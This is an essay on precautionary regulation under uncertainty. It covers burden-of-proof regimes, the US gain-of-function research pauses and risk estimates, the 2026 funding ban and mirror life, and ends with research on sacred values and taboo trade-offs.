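Often nobody has a usable figure for P. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require restriction in this situation, before anyone has proved harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motivation for the principle comes from cases like asbestos, where proof of a link to lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage.

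The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, proposed a stronger version. It called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

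The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to the weak version. The Commission wanted officials to start with a scientific evaluation that identifies a possible harm and describes the remaining uncertainty. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to review, and they should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The Commission rejected zero risk as a goal, though it thought a total ban might sometimes be the only possible response. It would reverse the burden of proof only case by case. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), the principle has no universally accepted definition, but most experts agree that it does not itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

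Philosophers have tried to make the idea more exact. One candidate is maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be far too timid. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Stephen Gardiner would therefore use it only under four conditions:

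- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum
- the rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes
- the threats are realistic

Even people who want to be cautious can disagree about what caution requires. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. People who follow maximin choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they would leave the lake untreated, because treatment could end with both a dead lake and harmed animals. People who follow minimax regret try to limit how much they could later regret their choice. They would treat the lake, because doing nothing might kill a lake they could have saved.

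The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this sort of trouble is unavoidable. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he accepts the weak versions of the principle and finds the Commission's guidance mostly sensible. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions create risks too. For example, lengthy drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines but delays medicines that would save lives, so the rule would forbid both approving a drug quickly and making patients wait for it.

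In Sunstein's view, the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. They also focus on vivid disasters without considering how likely they are, and neglect the side effects of regulation.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has attacked a caricature. The version Sachs defends applies only to serious threats and creates a presumption in favor of regulation, which a developer can overcome by meeting a standard that legislators have set. Legislators could choose a standard less strict than zero risk, even a test of whether benefits exceed costs, as long as the developer must prove it is met. He points out that US drug law already works roughly this way and the country still has a very innovative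 pharmaceutical industry.

Another reply is that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely as evenly balanced as Sunstein's argument requires. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which says that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. If a ban would itself trigger the principle, regulators have to demand better evidence of a threat before applying it. Ahteensuu (2007) likewise concludes that the charge of incoherence defeats only implausible interpretations of the principle.

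These replies show that a strong principle can be coherent. They also leave much of Sunstein's argument intact, because somebody still has to decide how much delay in useful drugs is acceptable for a given amount of protection. Sachs leaves that decision to legislators. His principle determines who must produce the evidence, but not how safe a product has to be.

### Licensing and liability

Under licensing, a developer must show that a product is safe enough before selling it. Under liability or later bans, the developer can sell at once, and victims or regulators must prove harm afterwards. The two systems might well reach the same result when evidence is plentiful, but when it is missing, the side that bears the burden of proof loses.

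The United States has put the burden of proof on companies for drugs and on regulators for industrial chemicals. After an untested medicine poisoned more than 100 people in the 1930s, Congress passed a 1938 law that required drug companies to apply before selling a new drug. At first an application succeeded unless regulators objected. Since 1962 companies have needed regulators' explicit approval, so a drug stays off the market if regulators do nothing. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict one. In 2011, Sachs partly blamed this law for the lack of basic toxicity data on most chemicals in products such as toys and cookware. In the European Union, consumers usually have to demonstrate that a product is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, according to EUR-Lex's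 official summary, *The precautionary principle*.

Who has the burden of proof affects how much people learn about a product's safety. A company that has to prove its product is safe has a reason to pay for studies, while one whose product is presumed safe until somebody proves otherwise may prefer not to look for harm. But the harm licensing causes can be hard to see. Patients who die because a good drug arrived late usually don't know that it would have saved them, so they are less likely to complain than the victims of a bad drug.

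Liability works best when victims can trace an injury to a product and its maker can afford to compensate them, so it works poorly for a slight rise in a common disease or a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. That is a good argument for licensing activities with a very large L, even in a country that relies mostly on lawsuits. Sachs himself doesn't think strong precaution should govern every risk. Some authors would divide the burden of proof by having opponents first produce some evidence of a serious danger and developers then supply the information needed for approval.

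### When a restriction stops the research

A developer can meet a burden of proof only if the law allows the necessary tests. If a ban covers research as well as use, n stops growing and nobody runs the experiments that would have a high q. The probability then stays roughly what it was when the ban began, and the ban's supporters can still truthfully say that nobody has proved the technology safe. The 1977 lawsuit against NIH's mouse experiment could have had this effect on recombinant DNA.

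The Commission's guidance includes two safeguards against this. Regulators may, in exceptional cases, allow people to use an unapproved product in tests. Governments that restrict something on incomplete evidence should also make sure that research continues. Similarly, a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows a country to restrict a product provisionally when the science is insufficient, but the country has to seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays.

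Sunset clauses address a different problem, which is that restrictions tend to continue by default. They require a law's supporters to win a new vote to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win one to repeal it. However, the law may expire before there is enough evidence to decide whether to renew it. The Commission preferred to tie how long a precautionary measure lasts to the progress of knowledge, so that the measure continues while the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. But such a measure can last indefinitely if nobody is in a hurry to get the data.

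A law could combine the two by setting a date for reconsideration and permitting and funding the studies lawmakers will need by then. A sunset clause without research may just make them repeat the original debate. A sunset clause also doesn't guarantee that a restriction will loosen, as the review of California's cloning ban showed.

The economist Alan Randall thinks a good precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more likely it is to produce evidence, the less proof of danger he would require before imposing it. Small trials and staged release serve both purposes well. Suppose 300 people use a product without harm, so the harm rate is probably no more than 1 percent. If regulators then let 3,000 people use it, they should expect at most about 30 injuries. If those 3,000 are also unharmed, the harm rate is probably no more than 0.1 percent, and regulators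 can allow 30,000 users without raising the plausible worst case above about 30 injuries.

Medicines go through a similar process, with trials before approval and monitoring afterwards. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators issue guidance telling companies to use the rule of three for side effects that did not occur in their trials, though this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

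Staged release is safe only if a small trial cannot do much harm. The harm must be roughly proportional to the number of users, appear before the next stage starts, and have no threshold that only a full release would cross. Most drug side effects probably meet these conditions, but a virus that spreads easily between people does not, because a single infection in the first trial could cause as much harm as a full release.

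## Pathogen research whose worst risk cannot be tested in advance

*Gain-of-function research* can mean any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it has nothing to do with pandemics. The policy dispute is about a small part of this research, in which scientists make a dangerous germ deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. They hope to learn how viruses come to spread easily between people and which natural germs might cause a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered germ will escape by accident or be stolen, and cause a pandemic itself.

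Researchers cannot safely test whether an altered flu virus spreads between people, because they would have to expose people to it. They use ferrets instead, but they disagree about how well ferrets predict spread between humans.

### The first pauses

In late 2011, US government advisers reviewed two unpublished papers from research teams that had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the advisers first asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 they reversed themselves and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes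 to 6 for the other.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the papers' lead authors, had agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. Like Paul Berg's committee in 1974, they paused their own research, but they maintained throughout that it was safe and important. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. One reason they gave was that NIH had drafted a framework for deciding which H5N1 studies to fund. The final version, from February 2013, required among other things that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important criterion. Creating a virus that would never appear in nature adds a danger without protecting people from a natural one.

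The second pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. Federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. The incidents showed that even the country's leading laboratories made serious mistakes, although none involved making a germ more dangerous. A group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic germs until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks".

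On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had completed "a robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. This condition for lifting the pause was procedural, so the government could meet it whatever the risk turned out to be.

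### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation for flu. Accident reports from US laboratories that handle dangerous germs listed four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory-year. In models of an escaped flu virus, one infection had a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading out of control. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic.

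To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure seems to be a slip, since their assumptions give about 17 million, and only 17 million fits the low end of their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

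Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret teams, replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same accident reports but adjusted them for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he began with less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 for special equipment and training, reduced the result by 65 percent for vaccination, and then reduced that by 80 percent for antiviral drugs. With ten people working there, this comes to less than one infection in a million years.

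He also divided the chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut their contacts from about 100 people to one or none, and by 2 because the altered virus spread less well than ordinary flu.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that someone in the laboratory catches the virus | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million | About 2,000 times |
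| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | About 20,000 times |
| Chance per year that the laboratory starts a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion, from their inputs | No figure, but he considers such totals unrealistic | – |

Very little of the difference comes from the accident data. Counting only viral infections, and counting by person instead of by laboratory, lowers the estimate by a factor of about 14. The published effectiveness of vaccines and drugs accounts for another factor of 14. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from Fouchier's allowances for equipment, reduced shedding, quarantine and weaker transmission. He conceded that nobody had measured how much his laboratory's equipment and training helped, but thought a factor of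 10 was conservative.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. By the rule of three, 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.2 percent they had used. Laboratories in several other countries had reported viral infections, and they thought many cases went unreported everywhere. Many of the workers in the original data were already vaccinated or promptly treated, so Fouchier was counting some of those benefits twice. They thought vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

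They also pointed out that his safeguards work only if an exposure happens inside the prepared laboratory and people notice it. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent out dangerous material because they believed it was harmless. Vaccinating workers in Rotterdam doesn't protect an unvaccinated worker who unknowingly receives the virus elsewhere.

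There is even less evidence on how often laboratory infections spread to other people. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 simulation study, US laboratories reported 11 infections of all kinds from 2004 to 2010, and none passed to another person. With so few cases, the true chance of onward spread could still be as high as about 24 percent. None of the infections was viral, so they are also a poor guide to flu.

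Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection is that a tiny calculated risk can be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier overlooked something important, and that the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 a year, the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure. On their assumptions about deaths, that means between 2 and 160 expected deaths a year from one laboratory.

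This makes the figure of 33 billion years hard to believe, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain. They acknowledged that the best laboratories might be safer than average and that a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly in people, and their range for expected deaths spans a factor of 700.

### The official assessment and its missing data

NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and the firm delivered its report in April 2016. NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. In Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two of the firm's researchers explain that they could supply only relative risks, meaning how much more dangerous one kind of experiment is than another. They had concluded that human error was the main source of danger, but they found almost no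 measurements of how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from other industries, mostly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no complete record of laboratory accidents and apparently did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had.

Other researchers took absolute numbers from the report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites it for an estimate that US research of this kind has a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year of accidentally causing a pandemic. The paper then doubles this range to include deliberate misuse and quadruples the result to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Given what Ritterson and Casagrande say about the data, these numbers deserve little confidence.

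Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, like the one US aviation set up after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. They thought $5 million a year, about a thousandth of one NIH institute's budget, could bring real progress in biosafety research and tracking. The government's advisers recommended an incident database, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not include that recommendation.

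Nobody can safely test whether an altered virus would cause a pandemic, but people can measure the early steps that could lead to one, such as how often lab workers spill something or fail to report an exposure. Better records would have narrowed the 2,000-fold disagreement about infections more than the 20,000-fold disagreement about spread, because spread depends partly on how an untested virus behaves in humans.

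### The case for the research

Defenders of the research consider nature the greater threat. Fouchier noted that flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century. If scientists know which genetic changes help an animal virus spread between mammals, health officials can watch for those changes and decide which strains need a vaccine. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in local H5N1 viruses, and using similar signs to judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9. Scientists for Science, a group that included the leaders of both ferret teams, added that research often has unexpected results, so nobody can accurately weigh its benefits in advance.

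Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and the strain behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the standard warning signs. They also think the research should be compared with what else the same money could fund, since safer research can have unexpected benefits too. An earlier paper, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applies the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical experiments. The code allows a risk to human life only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. This argument is ethical, but the objection would end if the research met that standard.

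The risk and the benefit also depend partly on whether strains that spread in ferrets would be dangerous in people. If only a quarter of them would be, the risk is a quarter of what critics feared, but three out of four warnings based on ferret experiments would be false alarms. Fouchier therefore can't easily argue both that his virus would probably spread poorly among people and that it shows officials which viruses will spread well. The experiments did show that H5N1 needs few changes to spread among mammals, which might justify preparing for it, but Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that governments had changed their H5N1 plans as a result.

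### From case-by-case review to a ban

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a review process based on the January guidance and ended the pause for the research it funds. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method existed, and whether the altered germ was a credible source of a future pandemic. According to Epstein, they considered only four projects in seven years. They approved two with changes, let a third go ahead without its riskier part, and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 responses to a survey of biosafety professionals reported work that might have qualified for review. Either many of these professionals misunderstood the definition of qualifying work, or most such work was not being reviewed.

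COVID-19 reopened the dispute. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city with live animal markets and a laboratory that altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin. In a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, by which he meant any work that made a virus more harmful. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute involved, insisted that it had not, using the term only for work that required the special review.

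People also disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused a flu epidemic in 1977. Some think it did, while Fouchier says nobody knows what happened. Calculating a risk from past experience requires knowing how many times the harm has occurred, and here even that number is disputed.

The pandemic did provide evidence that a virus that kills only a small share of those it infects can still do enormous damage. Government advisers therefore recommended that reviews also cover pathogens that are moderately contagious and moderately harmful, and the Biden administration's May 2024 policy used a broader definition along these lines. However, the policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, a decision Epstein found hard to explain.

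The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. In an executive order that month, President Trump told agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were still on hold in 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

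The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by changing a germ in any of several ways, such as making it more contagious or resistant to treatment, or by recreating an extinct one. It says such research should not take place "in any circumstance". Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the new review system exists. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, and extending it to them would require further legislation.

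*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness office (ASPR), calls the policy "risk-based." The policy's justification is a possible harm, but it doesn't estimate the risk or name a finding that would end the ban. Under the earlier rules, a laboratory could help its case by showing that it could do the work safely. Now researchers must show that their experiment will not produce a prohibited result, so better containment cannot make a prohibited project eligible. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban stays in force unless the policy is changed.

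The ban may not be absolute in practice, because a footnote directs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the possible harm. They could allow a study by deciding that it falls outside the definition. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told Huxiu's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the response to future outbreaks. An officer of the society would prefer that the government invest in safer facilities and training.

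### Mirror life

Scientists asked for restraint on mirror life before anyone could make it. Many of the molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, could in principle exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form of each, and a mirror microbe would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might be unable to stop mirror bacteria. They argued that nobody should create the bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

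Unlike the current US ban on gain-of-function research, this proposal states the conditions for lifting it, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to create the mirror organism. But the most direct evidence would again come from creating the organism, which the proposal forbids. Researchers could instead study how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. As with cloning and animal tests, people may disagree about whether such indirect evidence is enough.

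The July 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a short footnote to its list of dangerous outcomes. The footnote does not include the scientists' condition for lifting restrictions. Huxiu reports that scientists disagreed about whether to ban the work at this stage and that no government had yet passed a law against it.

Restricting mirror life has probably been easier than restricting flu research because few people would lose anything by it. The 2014 pause affected as many as 18 existing NIH projects, and flu researchers had built careers and laboratories around the work. Nobody has made a mirror microbe, so there is no record of benefits to weigh against the danger.

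### Whether such restrictions settle

Unlike the recombinant DNA rules, which mostly loosened after 1978, US rules on gain-of-function research have changed direction repeatedly. Researchers stopped some of the work in 2012 and resumed it in 2013. The government stopped funding in 2014, resumed it after 2017, widened its review in 2024 and replaced review with a ban in 2026.

This is probably because no finding about these viruses was strong enough to change either side's mind. The government tightened the rules after accidents with other germs, after a pandemic of unknown origin and after a change of president. It loosened them in 2017 after completing the process it had promised, although its own consultants still could not say how large the risk was. Ritterson and Casagrande think this uncertainty also left people arguing about how much risk was acceptable, a question that better data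 would not have settled.

The latest version is stricter than the earlier ones because it sets no condition for lifting the restrictions and gives laboratories less opportunity to show that their work is safe. It still may not last, because it is an executive policy on federal funding, which a later president can replace as easily as this one replaced the 2024 policy. Another frightening accident would make replacement less likely, while a pandemic that clearly came from animals might strengthen the case for resuming the research. More reversals therefore seem more likely than a stable rule, at least until governments collect the accident data and decide how much risk they will accept.

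## How sacred values resist trade-offs and evidence

The two sides in the dispute over pathogen research mostly agree that a large enough benefit could justify some risk, but they disagree about how large the benefit and the risk are. Some people refuse to make this kind of comparison because they think it treats something as tradable that shouldn't be.

Psychologists call what these people are protecting a *sacred value*. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, defines it as a value that a moral community treats as having a "transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary values such as money or trading it for them. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use *protected value* for much the same thing. They think these values come from rules about what a person may do, so people care whether they take part in a forbidden transaction, not only what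 results from it.

Tetlock adds that people profess sacred values but may not live by them. A parent who says a child's life is beyond price may still drive the child across town to save money on groceries.

### The marks of a sacred value

Some odd features of sacred values make sense if these values are rules about action. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe earlier research on people who hold such a value for forests. These people tend to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. They think they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect nobody's behavior. They are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. These answers are reasonable for someone who follows the rule "do not destroy forests", though someone who wanted as many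 trees as possible would answer differently.

In Baron and Spranca's account, people also think the rule binds everyone, including those who disagree with it, and get angry at the thought of trading the value away. Indifference to quantity is the least certain of these features. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reproduced it with one way of measuring preferences but not with another.

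Researchers identify sacred values with a survey question that grew out of this work. In one version, Baron and Leshner named an action, such as causing a fish species to go extinct, and asked people whether it was acceptable if the benefits were great enough or "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". Later surveys on modified food used a similar question that also mentioned small risks. Opposition is *consequence-insensitive* if a person says they would keep it no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.

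Asking only whether any benefit could justify an act does not separate a moral prohibition from a refusal to accept a serious harm. When Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students, 80 percent said it was never acceptable to expose steelworkers to hazardous chemicals, and 50 percent said the same about raising children's IQ through genetic engineering. The objection about steelworkers depends on the chemicals being harmful. If a study showed that they were harmless, the objection would no longer apply, and nobody would have given up a value. So a person who refuses every trade-off may still agree to lift a restriction if evidence shows that the harm is absent.

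### Condemned for thinking about it

A *taboo trade-off* exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) asked students from political groups about routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and about buying things like votes, body parts and the right to adopt a child. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of the purchases, which suggests that groups differ in what they hold sacred.

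In another experiment, 228 people each read one version of a story about a hospital administrator. In half of the versions, he had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy and spending it on equipment and salaries. In the other half, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Tetlock and colleagues also varied what he chose and how long he thought about it, then measured readers' outrage at his decision.

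| The administrator's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or $1 million: he keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: average for both outcomes | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy named Johnny and saving the hospital money. Most people wanted him to save Johnny, but they thought much less of him if he did so after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between two children, people preferred him to take his time. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with the phrase "to compare is to destroy", meaning that someone who works out the cash value of a friend has already failed as a friend, whatever the answer.

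People who only read about a taboo trade-off also wanted to do something virtuous, a response the researchers call *moral cleansing*. Willingness to volunteer for an organ donation campaign averaged 4.88 after the story about money and 4.06 after the one about two boys. It was highest, at 5.33, when the administrator had spent a long time weighing Johnny against the money. Readers may have felt contaminated by the idea, but Tetlock and colleagues concede that the story may instead have made the need for organs seem more urgent.

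### When a better offer makes people angrier

Most of the early experiments used invented stories and students with nothing at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people in the middle of a war over land: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises the researchers asked about, but only some rejected them no matter how much their own people would benefit. These absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees.

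The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One set for the settlers went as follows:

- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank, absorbs no Palestinian refugees, and lives beside a Palestinian state.
- **Deal with money:** the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

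Offering money reduced anger and support for violent resistance among people who opposed compromise but didn't hold the issue sacred, while it increased both among people who did. The same thing happened when the extra benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, so the problem was not just that money seemed vulgar.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists, although the researchers designed it to add no practical value. Among absolutist students, for example, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. It did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

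A newer issue can produce the same reaction. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of 75 Iranians, some of whom thought their country should not give up its nuclear program no matter what. That group was angrier about a disarmament deal if it included $40 billion for Iran. The sample was small, but the case is useful because the technology has no ancient religious meaning and the people with the sacred value wanted to keep it.

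### How evidence fails to persuade

These results suggest how a cost-benefit argument can backfire. Suppose an economist says that a forbidden technology would save $10 billion a year. The economist means this as a fact, but a listener who holds the prohibition sacred may hear an offer of $10 billion to give it up. If a better study then puts the savings at $20 billion, the offer seems more insulting to that listener, and the economist seems even less principled.

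This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested it with scientific findings about a technology. It probably applies more to findings about benefits than to findings about safety. Someone told that a dam will not harm any fish is not being asked to accept a trade-off, as they would be if told that cheap electricity is worth a few extinct species.

Politicians lose trust when they discuss trade-offs openly. *Tetlock and Taboo*, the economist Bryan Caplan's summary of Tetlock's research, describes a study of students' reactions to politicians' arguments about abortion. The more a politician acknowledged a difficult trade-off, the less their own side trusted them, and the other side gave them little credit. Only people deeply torn about abortion preferred the more complex argument.

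Evidence can fail in at least three ways to change the mind of someone with a sacred value, and these call for different responses.

**People who hold a sacred value may never look for evidence about it.** *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, in the MIT Press Reader, points out that these values make decisions easier, because people who don't drink never have to ask whether they have had enough. *What's bad is easy*, by Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, notes that people find some choices so repugnant that they refuse to make them. Someone who has settled a question this way has no reason to read even a good study about it.

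**People may disbelieve evidence or arguments that threaten a sacred value.** Tetlock and colleagues asked students to judge what-if claims about the life of Jesus, such as that he would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. Christian fundamentalists found these claims much less plausible than other students did, yet they reacted like everyone else to the same reasoning about ordinary families. People can also deny that they face a trade-off. When Baron and Leshner asked people to choose between cuts to two government programs, respondents said such choices "can always be avoided" in 23 percent of cases involving two protected values and 12 percent involving two ordinary ones.

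**People may believe the evidence and consider it irrelevant.** In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about an insurance executive who learned that houses in some towns were at least ten times as likely to suffer fire or burglary as houses in others. Some participants also read that the riskier towns were mostly Black. In that group, racial liberals were more likely than others to say that the company should not use the statistics, whether or not they were true, but no more likely to dispute their accuracy. More accurate figures would therefore have made no difference to them.

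Calling evidence irrelevant can be reasonable. Tetlock and colleagues point out that American courts often exclude informative evidence from trials because they value fair procedure above accuracy. A society may have good reasons to forbid some uses of true information, and anyone who argues against the prohibition has to address them.

### How firm the refusals are

Sacred values may be less absolute than people say. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine a benefit that would make a forbidden action acceptable. Among participants they challenged in this way on half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent on those items and barely changed on the others, from 46 to 47 percent.

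This worked only some of the time. In 51 cases, a person they challenged started with a protected value. The person dropped the value in 17 of these cases, thought of a counterexample but kept the value in 16, and could not think of a counterexample in 18. Most of the counterexamples also stayed within the same value, such as sacrificing one species to save others, so they did not show that the person would sacrifice a species for money.

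Baron and Leshner then varied the probability of harm. They asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat with various possible benefits, such as less child malnutrition, and possible harms, such as fatal allergies or the extinction of a wild plant. The researchers counted people as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only with no harm at all, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, these people still approved the wheat 43 percent of the time if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, but about 8 percent if it was 1 in 10.

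Anyone who treated the harm as infinitely bad would have refused at every probability above zero. Some people may have accepted because they rounded very small probabilities down to zero. But in another experiment, Baron and Leshner found that the number of harmful events also mattered, about as much for protected values as for others.

The wheat experiment is better evidence about demands for zero risk than about moral prohibitions. People called the wheat unacceptable "even if there is no harm" in only 4 percent of cases, while in 19 percent they said it was acceptable only without harm. Most participants with protected values were therefore worried about a consequence, so it isn't surprising that they became more willing as that consequence became less likely.

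Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems fair for many questionnaire answers, since people may not have thought about the matter before and lose nothing by changing their minds. It fits the West Bank results less well, because Ginges and colleagues found that raising the benefits hardened people's opposition when the issue was central to their lives. On the other hand, *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* argues that deference to sacred values has to decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

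Part of the disagreement may come from differences in who pays. The settlers considered hypothetical payments that they could refuse at no immediate cost. A government that must fund a sacred value every year, at the expense of hospitals and schools, may compromise sooner.

### From taboo to tragic trade-offs

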